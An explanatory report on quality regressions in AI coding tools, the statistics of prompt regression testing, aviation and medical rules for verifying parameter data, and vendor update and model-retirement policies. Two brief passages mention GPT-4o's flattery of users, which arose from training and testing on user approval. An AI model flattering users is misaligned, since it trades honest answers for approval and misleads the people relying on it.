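The effort setting controls how long a model reasons before it answers. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes took so long that Claude Code appeared frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results on most tasks but was much faster, so Anthropic made it the default and explained why in a message inside the program. Users could switch back, and Anthropic later made the setting easier to see, but most left it at medium. Many users complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic had measured this loss and accepted it, but it misjudged how much quality users would give up for speed, which a test of correct answers cannot measure.

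The bug came from an attempt to save money. Claude Code normally sends the model's earlier reasoning back with each request, so the model has a record of why it made its edits. Anthropic also keeps a processed copy of a recent conversation, called a cache, which makes the next request cheaper, and deletes it after a period of inactivity. A user who returned after more than an hour would have to pay to process the whole conversation again, so Anthropic decided to drop the old reasoning once, when the user returned.

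Suppose a developer comes back from a long lunch and sends three requests. Claude Code should have cleared the morning's reasoning before the first request and kept everything after that. Instead, it discarded all but the latest block of reasoning before every request, so by the third, Claude had lost its reasoning from the first. Claude repeated itself and made odd tool choices. The deletions also made the cache useless, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

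This code had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and an unrelated change hid it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. It later gave the faulty code to its AI code reviewer, which found the bug when it ran on Opus 4.7 and could see the related code, but not when it ran on Opus 4.6. However, Anthropic already knew the code had a bug, and it did not report how many false alarms the reviewer raises.

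A conventional test could have caught the bug without anyone having to judge the model's answers. It would move a simulated clock forward by an hour, send three requests and check that the third still contained the reasoning from the first.

The prompt line was meant to make Opus 4.7 less wordy. It limited the model to 25 words between tool calls (actions such as opening a file) and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Anthropic tested the line for several weeks, found no problem, and released it with Opus 4.7. While investigating the complaints, its engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line. The harm is plausible, since Anthropic says Opus 4.7's wordiness makes it smarter on hard problems.

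The 3% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Anthropic did not name the evaluation or give its size or margin of error, and if a company runs enough evaluations, one of them will probably show a drop by chance. The drop appeared in two models, which makes chance a less likely explanation, although both presumably worked on the same tasks. It was still reasonable to remove the line without proof, because doing so had almost no downside.

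### Why the complaints looked random

Each change reached different people at different times. Four developers who used Opus 4.6 throughout could have had quite different experiences:

| Developer | March 15 | April 1 | April 8 | April 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort, no long breaks | Lower effort | Lower effort | Normal | Length limit |
| Default effort, long breaks | Lower effort | Lower effort and bug | Bug | Length limit |
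| Chose high effort, no long breaks | Normal | Normal | Normal | Length limit |
| Chose high effort, long breaks | Normal | Bug | Bug | Length limit |

On April 1, the third developer could truthfully have told the other three that nothing was wrong. Two days before the length limit arrived, nobody had a problem. Anthropic started investigating in early March but at first could not distinguish the reports from its usual complaints.

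InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic's own staff were using different builds of Claude Code from the public, so they were poorly placed to notice the problems. It also describes an independent audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analyzed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing first. Anthropic's account does not confirm everything in her report, but her method is useful because counting a model's actions does not require anyone to grade its answers.

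Anthropic had a similar problem in 2025, when three faults in the systems that run its models overlapped. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), from August 5 one fault sent 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong kind of server. A routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic among its servers then raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. The second fault, a misconfiguration, put Thai or Chinese characters into some English answers, and the third, a compiler bug, sometimes excluded the most likely next word.

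Anthropic had used benchmarks and canary groups, but its evaluations missed the damage, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. They would also have been unlikely to encounter the first fault in its early weeks, when 0.8% of requests went to the wrong server. In a test of 100 requests, that is fewer than one on average. The company promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous testing on its live systems. Tests that call the models directly would not have caught the 2026 faults, which were in Claude Code.

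### How to test for worse behavior

Suppose the online shop wants to add "Answer in at most three sentences" to its chatbot's system prompt. A behavioral regression test would compare the old and new prompts in these steps:

1. The shop collects a fixed set of tasks, such as "Can I return a kettle I bought 40 days ago?", and writes down what a correct answer must contain.
2. It chooses a grader. This can be a program that looks for required facts, another language model with written criteria, or a person. For a coding assistant, the grader can run the finished code.
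3. It gives every task to the chatbot with each prompt, several times, because a model's answers vary.
4. It compares the two prompts task by task.
5. If the new prompt does worse, engineers use ablation to find the line responsible.
6. If the new prompt passes, the shop releases it to a small share of customers first.

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends including past failures in the test set and rerunning it whenever the model, the prompt or the documents the model consults change substantially. The grader should look for new factual errors or weakened refusals, since two good answers can be worded differently.

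### How many tasks a test needs

A score on a limited set of tasks is only an estimate. If the chatbot answers 80% of all customers' questions correctly, its score on 100 of them will typically be a few points too high or too low. The standard error, which measures this variation, is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is about twice that, so a score of 80% is compatible with true rates from about 72% to 88%. If the new prompt lowered the true rate to 77%, a test with a separate set of 100 tasks for each version would have less than a one-in-ten chance of detecting the drop.

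To plan a better test, statisticians usually accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and ask for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which they call 80% power. If each version gets its own tasks, the number needed per version is

7.85 × (p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)) / d²

where p and q are the two success rates and d is the difference between them. The 7.85 comes from the 5% and 80% targets. A fall from 80% to 77% needs 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.177) / 0.0009, or about 2,900 tasks per version.

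Giving both versions the same tasks greatly reduces this number, because neither version can do better just by getting an easier set. Only the tasks on which the versions disagree then count. If they disagree on 10% of tasks, a three-point fall means the old prompt alone succeeds on 6.5% and the new one alone on 3.5%. If f is the share of tasks on which they disagree, the number becomes 7.85 × (f − d²) / d², or about 860 tasks in this example.

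| Fall to detect | Separate tasks, per version | Same tasks, 10% disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 80% to 75% | 1,100 | 310 |
| 80% to 77% | 2,900 | 860 |
| 80% to 79% | 25,600 | 7,800 |

Miller (2024) makes slightly different assumptions in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* and gets a similar figure, 969 questions for a three-point difference. He suggests that new evaluations should have at least 1,000 questions.

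*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple test based on the disagreements. If the two versions are equally good, each disagreement is as likely to favor one as the other. Suppose the shop's score falls from 80 to 72 on 100 tasks because ten answers got worse and two got better. The chance of a split at least that bad by luck alone is about 2%. If 24 answers got worse and 16 got better, the score would also fall by eight points, but the chance would be about 13%.

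The researchers tested compressed models rather than prompt edits. Rerunning an unchanged model, or running it on other hardware, reversed 1.3% to 2.8% of its scores, so a company that treated every newly failed task as a regression would waste a lot of time. With about 20,000 tasks, the researchers could detect a fall as small as 0.3 points in one model.

Repeating each task removes some of the noise. In Miller's example with 198 questions, the smallest difference between two models that can be reliably detected is 13.2 points if each question is asked once, and 7.5 if each is asked ten times. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that the variation in a model's answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions does, so repetition is often worthwhile. Miller warns against making the model less random instead, because that changes the behavior being tested.

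However, ten answers to each of 86 questions provide much less information than one answer to each of 860. Related questions also provide less information than unrelated ones. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the true standard error was three times what a simple calculation gave. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research that found that typical evaluation software gives standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

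A test that finds no significant drop may be too small to detect one. If the old and new prompts are run on the same 100 tasks and their results differ on 10% of them, the margin of error is about six points either way, so a measured change of zero is still compatible with a six-point loss. With 860 tasks, the margin is about two points. The shop should decide in advance how large a loss it would accept, and release the prompt only if the results rule out a larger one.

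### Finding the line and the users affected

Ablating a 40-line prompt, by removing one line at a time and running 860 tasks on each version, takes 34,400 runs before any repeats. Even if no line mattered, about two would look harmful or helpful by chance at the 5% significance level, so engineers should retest any suspicious line on new tasks.

Removing one line at a time can also miss a fault. If the shop's prompt says "Answer in at most three sentences" in one place and "Be brief" in another, removing either line may change nothing, because the other still keeps answers short. Anthropic says its length limits did harm in combination with other prompt changes. *Instruction Bleed* (2026) recommends rerunning the tests for all existing blocks of instructions whenever developers add a new one. A forty-line prompt has 780 pairs of lines, so the paper suggests testing a sample of combinations.

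An average over all tasks can hide serious damage to a few users. Suppose a bug like Anthropic's affects the 5% of sessions that users resume after a long break, and lowers their success rate from 80% to 60%. The overall rate falls by one point, which takes about 25,600 sessions from each version to detect. If engineers looked only at resumed sessions, they would need about 80 from each version, roughly the number in 1,600 sessions of all kinds. But they would have to suspect that long breaks matter, or routinely check many such groups.

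Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, argue for testing groups of this kind, which they call slices. They used five versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, now outdated, to label comments as toxic or harmless, with four prompts and two collections of text. Accuracy fell in 58.8% of the combinations of prompt and model update, and 70.2% of those falls were greater than 5%. The size of the falls is better evidence than their number, because chance alone would lower about half of the scores if nothing had really changed.

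The losses were uneven. In a collection of discussions among programmers, 90% of the newly wrong labels were on toxic discussions, which made up only 42.5% of the collection. An overall score would not have shown that the model was mostly getting worse at finding toxic comments. Ma and colleagues defined their slices using descriptions that came with the data. *CASPER* (2026) proposes a way to automate slice-based testing.

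Ma and colleagues also found that the same update could help one prompt and hurt another, and that the best prompt for one model was not always the best for the next. These findings support Anthropic's promise to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

### Bad graders and useless tasks

Even random grading errors make a fall in the success rate harder to detect. Suppose the shop's grader rejects 10% of good answers and accepts 20% of bad ones. A true success rate of 80% then appears as 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 76%, and 77% appears as 73.9%. The three-point fall now measures only 2.1 points, so the shop would need about 6,700 separate tasks per version to detect it, instead of 2,900. The shop could have people grade a sample of the same answers to estimate the grader's error rates, then use those rates to correct the scores.

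A biased grader does more harm, because adding tasks does not correct the bias. If the grader gives short answers higher scores, the three-sentence prompt may pass even though the answers now leave out the exception for faulty kettles. OpenAI made a related mistake with GPT-4o when it trained and tested the model on users' approval.

Graders also fail for mundane reasons. Kübler and colleagues had to leave out a mathematics test for one large model because a mismatch in how the software read the answers gave even the unmodified model a score near zero. That score could hardly fall further, so the test would have missed almost any loss of mathematical skill.

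Very easy and very hard tasks have the same weakness. Kübler and colleagues ran a model ten times on 12,032 questions, with some randomness, and it was always right or always wrong on 5,604 of them. They recommend removing such tasks when testing for a decline. Doing so nearly halved the set and, in two trials, kept at least 85% of the disagreements. As models improve, more tasks become too easy to reveal small differences, so a company has to keep adding harder ones. It should still keep some easy tasks, because a bad prompt edit can break things that no compressed model got wrong, such as answering in the customer's language.

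*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes two ways to check the test itself. The test should find no difference between two sets of answers from the same model, and it should detect a known difference between versions. The shop could create a known difference by telling its chatbot to omit the exceptions to the return policy, much as Microsoft sent out a faulty configuration to check that its Food Taster would stop it.

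### Releasing the change to users

Anthropic has promised to gradually release any change that might make Claude Code less capable, with a soak period in which only a limited group has the change. It also wants more of its staff to use the public version.

During a gradual release, the company could count how often developers undo an edit, or how often the model edits a file without reading it first. The users who get the change should be chosen at random, because volunteers may work differently from everyone else. If several changes are being tested at once, engineers can estimate the effect of each by assigning it at random, independently of the others. With two changes, each given to half the trial users, about a quarter get both, a quarter get neither and the rest get only one. Anthropic could then have compared users with and without the idle-session change even while the lower effort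 setting was live.

### What developers actually do

Few software projects seem to test prompts this carefully. *Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,262 prompt changes in 243 open-source projects. Only 204 of the 931 messages that developers saved with these changes (21.9%) mentioned the prompt, and most of those were as vague as "Tweak prompts". Additions made up 30.1% of the edits and removals only 8.8%, so prompts tend to accumulate instructions. The researchers confirmed 15 changes that introduced a contradiction. One prompt contained an instruction to write chapters that were "not short" and, later, the instruction "Keep it short!"

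They then tried to check whether the changes had worked. Of 101 projects that had described a prompt change, only seven had suitable tests or example inputs. The model's answers changed as intended in four of these, stayed the same in two and changed in an unintended way in one. Seven cases are too few to estimate how often prompt edits fail, and the other 94 projects had published no easy way to check theirs. Commercial companies may do better, since they can keep private test sets.

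Newer research suggests the gap remains. In *Testing the Untestable?*, Magalhaes, Santos and Stuart-Verner (2025) examined reports by 99 students who had built applications on language models. The students commonly tried out their applications by hand, wrote conventional tests for parts of the code and kept revising their prompts. *Instruction Bleed* found that none of the systems it examined tested how blocks of instructions affect one another.

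*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026) looked at projects that build AI agents, programs in which a model takes actions over several steps. Most of the projects' tests were conventional ones, which catch faults such as a program misreading the details of a tool call. Tests of what the agent does over several steps were much less systematic.

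## The Airbus A400M crash of 2015, and how aircraft and medical device rules treat data

Most software developers can change a prompt or a setting without proving to anyone that the product still works, but regulators expect makers of aircraft and medical devices to verify safety-related data as well as code. Even so, missing data contributed to the crash of an Airbus A400M near Seville, Spain, on May 9, 2015, which killed four of the six people on board.

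### Three engines without their data

The A400M is a military transport plane with four turboprop engines, each controlled by its own computer. The Irish Times article *Spain plane crash may have been due to missing data* explains that each computer needs torque calibration parameters, a set of numbers unique to its engine. Torque is the twisting force that turns the propeller. Without these numbers, the computer cannot interpret the information from its engine.

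The plane was on a test flight before delivery to Turkey. Airbus workers had installed the engine software on the ground. *Airbus knew of software vulnerability before A400M crash* (Hepher, 2017) reports that the installation failed at first and wiped the data for three engines. The workers then uploaded the software again, but this did not restore the missing files. Hepher, a Reuters reporter, had seen extracts from the Spanish military investigators' confidential report and spoken to three people familiar with the inquiry.

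The flight went wrong within minutes:

1. After takeoff, the power of three engines froze, at maximum according to Hepher's sources.
2. Air traffic controllers told the crew to stay at 1,500 feet, so the pilots reduced power.
3. The three engines dropped to flight idle, a very low power setting, and stayed there whatever the pilots did.
4. With only one engine responding, the plane crashed into a field.

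Airbus confirmed in a statement, based on the flight recorders, that engine power froze and then dropped to idle. Australian Aviation's *Investigators say engines stuck in ‘flight idle’ on crashed A400M* quotes the statement. The account of the controllers' order comes from Hepher's unnamed sources.

The computers apparently worked as designed. Freezing the power is meant to stop a fault in one engine from causing more damage, and the plane can still fly on the other three. Facebook's name servers had a similar weakness in 2021, when they all lost their connection at once.

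Suppose an installation wipes an engine's data once in a thousand times. If each engine's data were lost independently, the chance of losing it for at least three of the four engines would be about four in a billion. But if one fault in the installation equipment can wipe several engines' data, the chance could be close to one in a thousand. A person who knew the project told Reuters that nobody had imagined three engines failing in this way.

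### The warnings, and what is still secret

In October 2014, seven months before the crash, the engine makers warned Airbus and the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) that installation errors could erase engine data and that technicians might not be alerted before takeoff. The warning concerned human error, whereas investigators found that the 2015 fault was technical. They still concluded that the response had been inadequate and that the warning should have led to a fuller analysis of the installation process.

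The plane gave the pilots no warning until it was 120 meters up. Regulators had reviewed this design in 2014 and approved it because a failure seemed unlikely and the installation procedure included extra checks. The safety of the flight therefore depended on those checks. If the engine computer had checked for its calibration data at startup and alerted the crew when it was missing, the pilots could have stayed on the ground.

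Airbus and the engine makers' consortium also disagreed about who should have installed the software. The consortium claimed authority under civil rules and said its own staff should have done it with its equipment. Airbus claimed authority under military rules, and Spanish officials agreed with Airbus.

After the crash, European owners of the A400M were told to stop using the computer system that had installed the software. Airbus said operators had checked every delivered A400M and found no similar fault, according to AIN's *Faulty Engine Control Software Caused A400M Crash* (2015).

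The full investigation report has not been released. Ministerio de Defensa's *Real Decreto 1099/1994* (1994), the Spanish decree on military air accidents, requires investigators to send their reports to military chiefs, flight-safety organizations and any court that asks, but does not require them to publish the reports. EASA also kept its directive to A400M buyers private. Press accounts do not explain why the first installation failed, or why the checks afterwards missed the loss. The Aviation Safety Network, which keeps a database of accidents, says its entry on the crash is based only on news, social media or unofficial sources.

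### How aircraft rules treat parameter data

DO-178C is the main standard for software on civil aircraft. It assigns software a level based on how much harm a failure could do, from A (could cause a crash) to E (no effect on safety). Higher levels require more evidence.

DO-178C uses the term "parameter data item" for a set of values that a program loads separately, and treats it as part of the software, with its own level, requirements and verification. A maker therefore can't avoid checking a file by calling it data. DO-178C was published after the A400M's first flight in 2009, so the plane's makers probably worked to the previous edition, which lacked DO-178C's two objectives for such files.

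The Forum for Aeronautical Software (2022) explains what each of the two objectives requires and how they differ. The forum is a user group of the organizations that publish the standard, and its papers are not official guidance.

- The file must be correct and complete. It must contain everything the requirements define and nothing else, and each value must be correct and consistent with the others. This applies at levels A to D.
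- The checks must have covered every element of the file. This applies at levels A to C, with independent verification at levels A and B.

The second objective resembles the rule that tests must exercise all of a program's code. A large file can pass many tests even if none of them uses a particular value. CrowdStrike's tests had this kind of gap for field 21.

Engineers often cannot fill in the file before certification. *Parameter Data Items Clarifications* (Forum for Aeronautical Software, 2020) gives the example of an engine computer that measures air pressure to calculate how much fuel the engine needs. Each pressure sensor has slightly different errors, so the factory measures them and loads a table of corrections. There could be thousands of tables, so regulators certify the program for a table of a given size and range, and the factory checks each engine's values later.

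Suppose the program accepts corrections from −5 to +5 kilopascals, and engineers have verified it over that range. One sensor reads 100 when the true pressure is 96, so it needs a correction of −4:

| Value in the file | What the program does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | Accepts it | Calculates 96, the true pressure |
| −9 | Rejects it as out of range | The factory finds the error before delivery |
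| Missing | Rejects the incomplete table | The factory loads the file again |
| +4 | Accepts it | Calculates 104, which is 8% too high |

The program rejects the second and third files only if its makers built in those checks, so they should also test it with bad files. If another sensor really needs a correction of −9, the factory can reject that sensor. The alternative is to widen the permitted range, which means changing the requirements, verifying the program again over the new range and getting the change approved.

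The range check cannot catch the wrong sign in the last row, so the factory has to compare the finished computer's reading with a known pressure. The forum warns that errors within the valid range can affect safety, and says the factory needs an approved process for creating and checking the values. Its examples of good practice include testing the file in the complete system and using a checksum, a number calculated from the file's contents that changes if the file is damaged.

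The software that creates or checks the file may also need approval. If a tool fills in the values and nobody verifies the result, the maker has to show that the tool is reliable. Airlines may change parameter data freely only if the change cannot harm safety, increase the crew's workload or interfere with protected parts of the software.

Both objectives concern the contents of a file, but the A400M's computers had lost their data, so a correct file in the factory's records would not have helped the pilots. Makers also have to check that each computer has the right data after installation, and preferably each time it starts.

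Navigation databases, which list runways, radio beacons and flight routes, come under a separate standard, DO-200B. They normally change every 28 days, so certifying each edition as new software would be impractical. DO-200B instead sets requirements for the process that collects, converts and delivers the data, which must keep the data accurate and complete and record where each item came from. Publishers know the release dates in advance, so they have time for checks that CrowdStrike's and Cloudflare's fast update channels lacked.

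### When a medical device change needs a new submission

Many medical devices reach the US market through a submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) called a 510(k), in which the maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The maker must submit a new 510(k) for any change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, and for any major change to its intended use.

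FDA guidance from 2017 applies this test to software. For an infusion pump, which delivers drugs into a patient's vein at a set rate, the usual answers would be:

| Change | New submission? |
|---|---|
| Closing a security hole, with no other effect | No |
| Fixing a bug so that the pump again meets its cleared specification | No |
| Changing an alarm that prevents a dangerous overdose | Yes |
| Changing the delivery method in a way that could significantly affect accuracy | Yes |

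The maker decides which case applies and records its reasons, though the FDA may later disagree. The decision depends on the effect on patients, so a new table of numbers can need a submission if it changes how accurately the pump delivers a drug, even if no code has changed.

Hospitals can change some of a pump's data themselves. Modern pumps have a drug library, which lists drugs with their usual concentrations and dose limits. A nurse can override a soft limit after a warning but cannot exceed a hard limit. If a drug's hard limit is 40 milliliters an hour and a nurse types 100 instead of 10, the pump blocks the entry.

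The pump maker is responsible for the program that reads the library and enforces the limits. The hospital sets the limits, because children's wards and intensive care units need different ones. Pharmacists typically draft the library, colleagues check it, and a committee of doctors, nurses and pharmacists approves it before the hospital sends it to the pumps.

This division of work is much like the one for an aircraft sensor and has the same weakness. If a pharmacist types 400 instead of 40 as the hard limit, the pump may accept the library and later allow the nurse's mistake. Hospitals also need to check which version each pump is using, since pumps that are switched off or in use may not load a new library immediately.

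### Approving changes in advance

Retraining a machine-learning device on more data may improve it, but each improvement could need a new submission to the FDA. In December 2022 Congress gave the agency explicit authority to approve a predetermined change control plan, in which the maker describes future changes before making them. The FDA finalized its guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

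One early device with such a plan was Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorized in February 2020, before Congress acted. The software uses AI to help medical staff without specialist training capture ultrasound images of the heart. A plan has three parts, which an invented example for a device of this kind can illustrate:

| Part of the plan | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Retrain the model on more scans so that staff get a usable image faster |
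| Modification protocol | Test it on 500 new patients, and release it only if at least 95% of the images are good enough for diagnosis |
| Impact assessment | The new scans may come mostly from one brand of scanner, so include several brands in the test |

If 96% of the images pass, the maker can release the new model without another submission. If only 94% pass, it cannot release the model under the plan or lower the target to 93% after seeing the result, because the FDA approved the target as part of the plan. A version that guides lung scans would be outside the plan however well it performed, because the plan covers only heart images.

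The protocol must also describe how the maker will manage its data, retrain the model and deliver the update. These requirements cover several of the safeguards used for code, but a plan does not automatically give a hospital the right to refuse an update. A plan is also only as good as its tests, as OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o's flattery suggests.

### Costs and results

The FDA aims to decide on a 510(k) within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the maker to answer questions. A company that wanted to retrain a model four times a year would have an application under review almost all the time. The company might instead save up its improvements for one large update, which would delay them and make any new fault harder to trace.

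Delays can affect safety fixes too. The medical technology company BD stopped most sales of its Alaris infusion pumps in early 2020 because of software problems, and resumed full sales only after the FDA cleared an updated version in July 2023. Hospitals that already had the pumps waited more than three years for the complete set of corrections, partly because of the review and partly because BD had to prepare the new version and its application.

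The best-known evidence for checking changes is an old FDA analysis of 3,140 device recalls from 1992 to 1998, which attributed 242 to software. In 192 of those, or 79%, the defect was introduced when the maker changed the software after the device first went on sale. Reviewing only the first version of a device would therefore have missed most of the software defects that led to recalls. However, the figure does not separate data from code or include the number of safe changes, so it cannot show how risky a typical data change is.

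There is less evidence on the burden imposed by the aircraft rules for parameter data. In *基于 DO-178C 的参数数据项适航审定策略*, Zhong, Tan and Zhang (2025) describe problems that Chinese software makers have had getting such data certified. They propose a certification strategy and report that it worked in practice, but they are judging their own proposal.

### Machine learning, and what a chatbot lacks

DO-178C requires evidence that each value in a parameter data file is correct. An engineer can check a pressure correction of −4, for example, against a sensor. A model's weights are also values that a program loads, but nobody can say what one weight among millions should be, because it has no meaning apart from the others. Certifying a model therefore depends on evidence about its training data and behavior.

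EASA has developed guidance on such evidence, and in November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Its approach relies on an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the system is designed to work. For a camera system that finds runways, the domain might be daylight, visibility of at least five kilometers and paved runways. Engineers must show that the training and test data cover those conditions, and the aircraft needs a way to detect when it has left them.

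SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, have also been working on a development process for machine learning. It focuses on models that engineers train beforehand and that do not keep learning in flight. A fixed model can still make mistakes, but the aircraft flies with the same model that engineers tested.

All these rules assume that a product has a defined purpose, a limited range of inputs and an agreed way to recognize a bad result. An infusion pump delivers drugs at a rate the hospital can limit to 40 milliliters an hour. A general chatbot may get a question about a kettle, a tax return or a suicidal friend, and there may be no single right answer to any of them. Its maker can limit the length of a message, but that doesn't limit the subject or how much harm a bad answer could do.

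A company can restore some of these conditions by narrowing what the product does. If the online shop's chatbot answers only questions about returns, the shop can list the permitted subjects, write down the correct policy and set a minimum score for each new prompt or model. A general chatbot has no such list, and any proposal to put change control plans into AI law would have to address that.

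## Who decides when an update takes effect: content staging and pinned model versions

In July 2024 CrowdStrike's customers could hold back new versions of the sensor but not Rapid Response Content, which included the rules that crashed their machines. Mount Holyoke College, which uses the product, says the sensor is one version behind the newest by default, so on most computers it is not much more than 30 days old. A cautious customer could therefore have a month-old sensor reading rules only minutes old. Petri's *CrowdStrike to Give Customers Better Control Over Falcon Sensor Updates* reports that administrators criticized the company for giving them too little control.

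### What CrowdStrike's customers can control now

CrowdStrike's *content_update_policy*, a guide for administrators who manage these settings with scripts, divides content into four categories: sensor operations, system-critical content, vulnerability management, and rapid response lists of what to allow or block. For each category, a customer can choose between these options:

- Early access, which suits test machines.
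- General release, either at once or after a delay of 1 to 72 hours.
- Pause, which is not available for system-critical content.
- A pinned version, which stays in place until the customer changes it. The guide allows this for every category, including system-critical content.

Different groups of machines can have different settings. A hospital might give its test computers early access, its office computers the general release, and its operating-room computers the same release a day later.

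In July 2024, CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes, so machines with a one-hour delay would have started to receive it 18 minutes before the withdrawal. Machines with a two-hour delay would have avoided it, assuming that CrowdStrike's system drops a withdrawn file instead of delivering it late.

A delay protects a customer only because others get the update first. If everyone chose a 72-hour delay, a fault that CrowdStrike's tests and early-access machines had missed would still reach all customers at the same time, three days later.

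Delay also has a drawback, which is probably why a sample policy labeled "conservative" in CrowdStrike's guide doesn't delay rapid response content at all, though it holds back sensor-operations content for 72 hours and system-critical content for 48. The four content categories don't match the terms CrowdStrike used in 2024, so it is unclear which would now cover the rules in Channel File 291, the file that caused the crash. If those rules count as system-critical, customers can delay or pin them but not pause them.

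### Delta's lawsuit

Delta Air Lines canceled about 7,000 flights in five days after the crash and says it lost more than $500 million. In October 2024 it sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court. Its claims include computer trespass, which means using somebody's computer without permission. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* quotes Delta's allegation that CrowdStrike installed the update "contrary to Delta's election not to receive automatic updates".

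CrowdStrike replies that its subscription agreement with Delta authorized it to access and update the airline's systems, according to ch-aviation's *US court allows Delta to pursue lawsuit over cyber outage*. Both companies' accounts could be accurate. If Delta's "election" was the setting for sensor versions, CrowdStrike could have fully complied with it and still sent the new rules.

On May 16, 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let the trespass and gross negligence claims proceed. At that stage a judge asks only whether the claims would be valid if the allegations were true, so she did not decide whether Delta had refused the update. She rejected the fraud claim, at least for statements CrowdStrike made before the companies signed their agreement in June 2022. Delta had already withdrawn its claims for product liability and for violations of Georgia's Fair Business Practices Act.

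Delta may recover little even if it wins. The agreement limits liability, and CrowdStrike's lawyer expects any damages to stay in the single-digit millions, less than 2% of what Delta says it lost. CrowdStrike and Microsoft blame Delta's slow recovery on its old computer systems and its refusal to accept their help. United Airlines canceled only about 1,500 flights, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *DOT drops investigation of Delta for CrowdStrike outage* (2026). That comparison is relevant to how much of Delta's loss CrowdStrike caused, but not to whether Delta had consented to the update.

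In its report for the quarter that ended April 30, 2026, CrowdStrike said that it and Delta were still gathering evidence from each other. In June, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that CrowdStrike had also sued Delta and that both suits were pending. So the court had not yet ruled on whether a supplier may send new content to a customer who has turned off automatic updates.

### Model names that move and names that stay put

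A business that builds on a language model makes a similar choice when it types the model's name into its program. Suppose the online shop's chatbot runs on GPT-5. The name `gpt-5-2025-08-07` refers to a snapshot, a fixed copy of the model that the shop keeps getting until OpenAI shuts it down. The name `gpt-5` is an alias for whichever snapshot OpenAI chooses.

Anthropic's model names are easy to misread. According to its documentation, `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the newest dated snapshot of that version, while the similar-looking `claude-sonnet-4-6` is a fixed snapshot. Anthropic dropped the dates with its 4.6 generation and warns that many people wrongly expect the undated names to move to newer snapshots. In 2025, Anthropic's *Models overview* stated that aliases for the older models typically moved within a week of a new release, and it recommended dated names for finished products.

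Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud and lets customers choose how to upgrade. The shop can have its model upgraded automatically when Microsoft makes a newer version the default, only when its current version is retired, or never. With the last setting, the chatbot stops working on the retirement date unless somebody has chosen a new version by then.

| Company | Fixed version | What can change by itself | Notice before retirement |
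|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Dated snapshot | Undated aliases | At least 6 months for most models, 3 months for specialized and image models, as little as 2 weeks for previews |
| Anthropic | Dated name, or any name from 4.6 on | Short names of older models | At least 60 days |
| Microsoft | Version the customer selects | Deployments set to upgrade automatically | A published date for each version; some models retire without first closing to new customers |
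| Google (2025 policy) | Named stable model | Names ending in "latest" | At least 2 weeks for previews |

Anthropic's *模型棄用*, the Chinese edition of its retirement policy, adds that requests to a retired model fail. The company usually gives little more than the minimum notice. It gave 60 days for Claude Haiku 3, 62 for Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4, and 114 for Sonnet 3.7, calculated from the dates in Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. Anthropic also publishes the earliest date it might retire each current model (October 7, 2027, for Haiku 5.5), which makes planning easier.

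OpenAI gave GPT-5's users the full six months' notice, from June 11 to December 11, 2026, but gave users of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 only three months, from October 14, 2026, to January 14, 2027. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but it gave neither reason for the three-month notice.

During the notice period, the shop has to test a replacement, rewrite any prompts that no longer work and test again. OpenAI's testing tool was due to close on November 30, eleven days before GPT-5's shutdown, although OpenAI pointed customers to another tool. The recommended replacement can also change. A reply to *Clarification needed*, a question on OpenAI's developer forum, lists GPT-5.5 as the successor to GPT-5. By mid-November OpenAI recommended GPT-6.1 Sol, so a shop that had tested promptly was preparing for a model OpenAI no longer recommended.

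The customer asked whether switching from a dated snapshot of GPT-5 mini to the alias would safely keep the chatbot running. Switching would not have helped, because OpenAI lists the same shutdown date for both names.

Companies retire models because keeping them available costs money and takes effort. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* acknowledges that retirement also has drawbacks for research and for users who value a particular model. Scientists cannot repeat an experiment on a model that is no longer available. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its models, but preserving them does not keep products that depend on a retired model working.

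### A dated name that Google redirected

In May 2025 Google released a new preview of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model, dated May 6, and redirected requests for the previous preview, dated March 25, to the new one. Developers whose programs specified the March version began getting answers from the May model without changing anything, and some complained.

Google had warned customers not to expect stability by labeling the March model a preview. Still, a date in a model's name suggests that the model will not change, and a developer who wanted the newest version would have had no reason to include the date. Google could have shut down the March version on an announced date instead.

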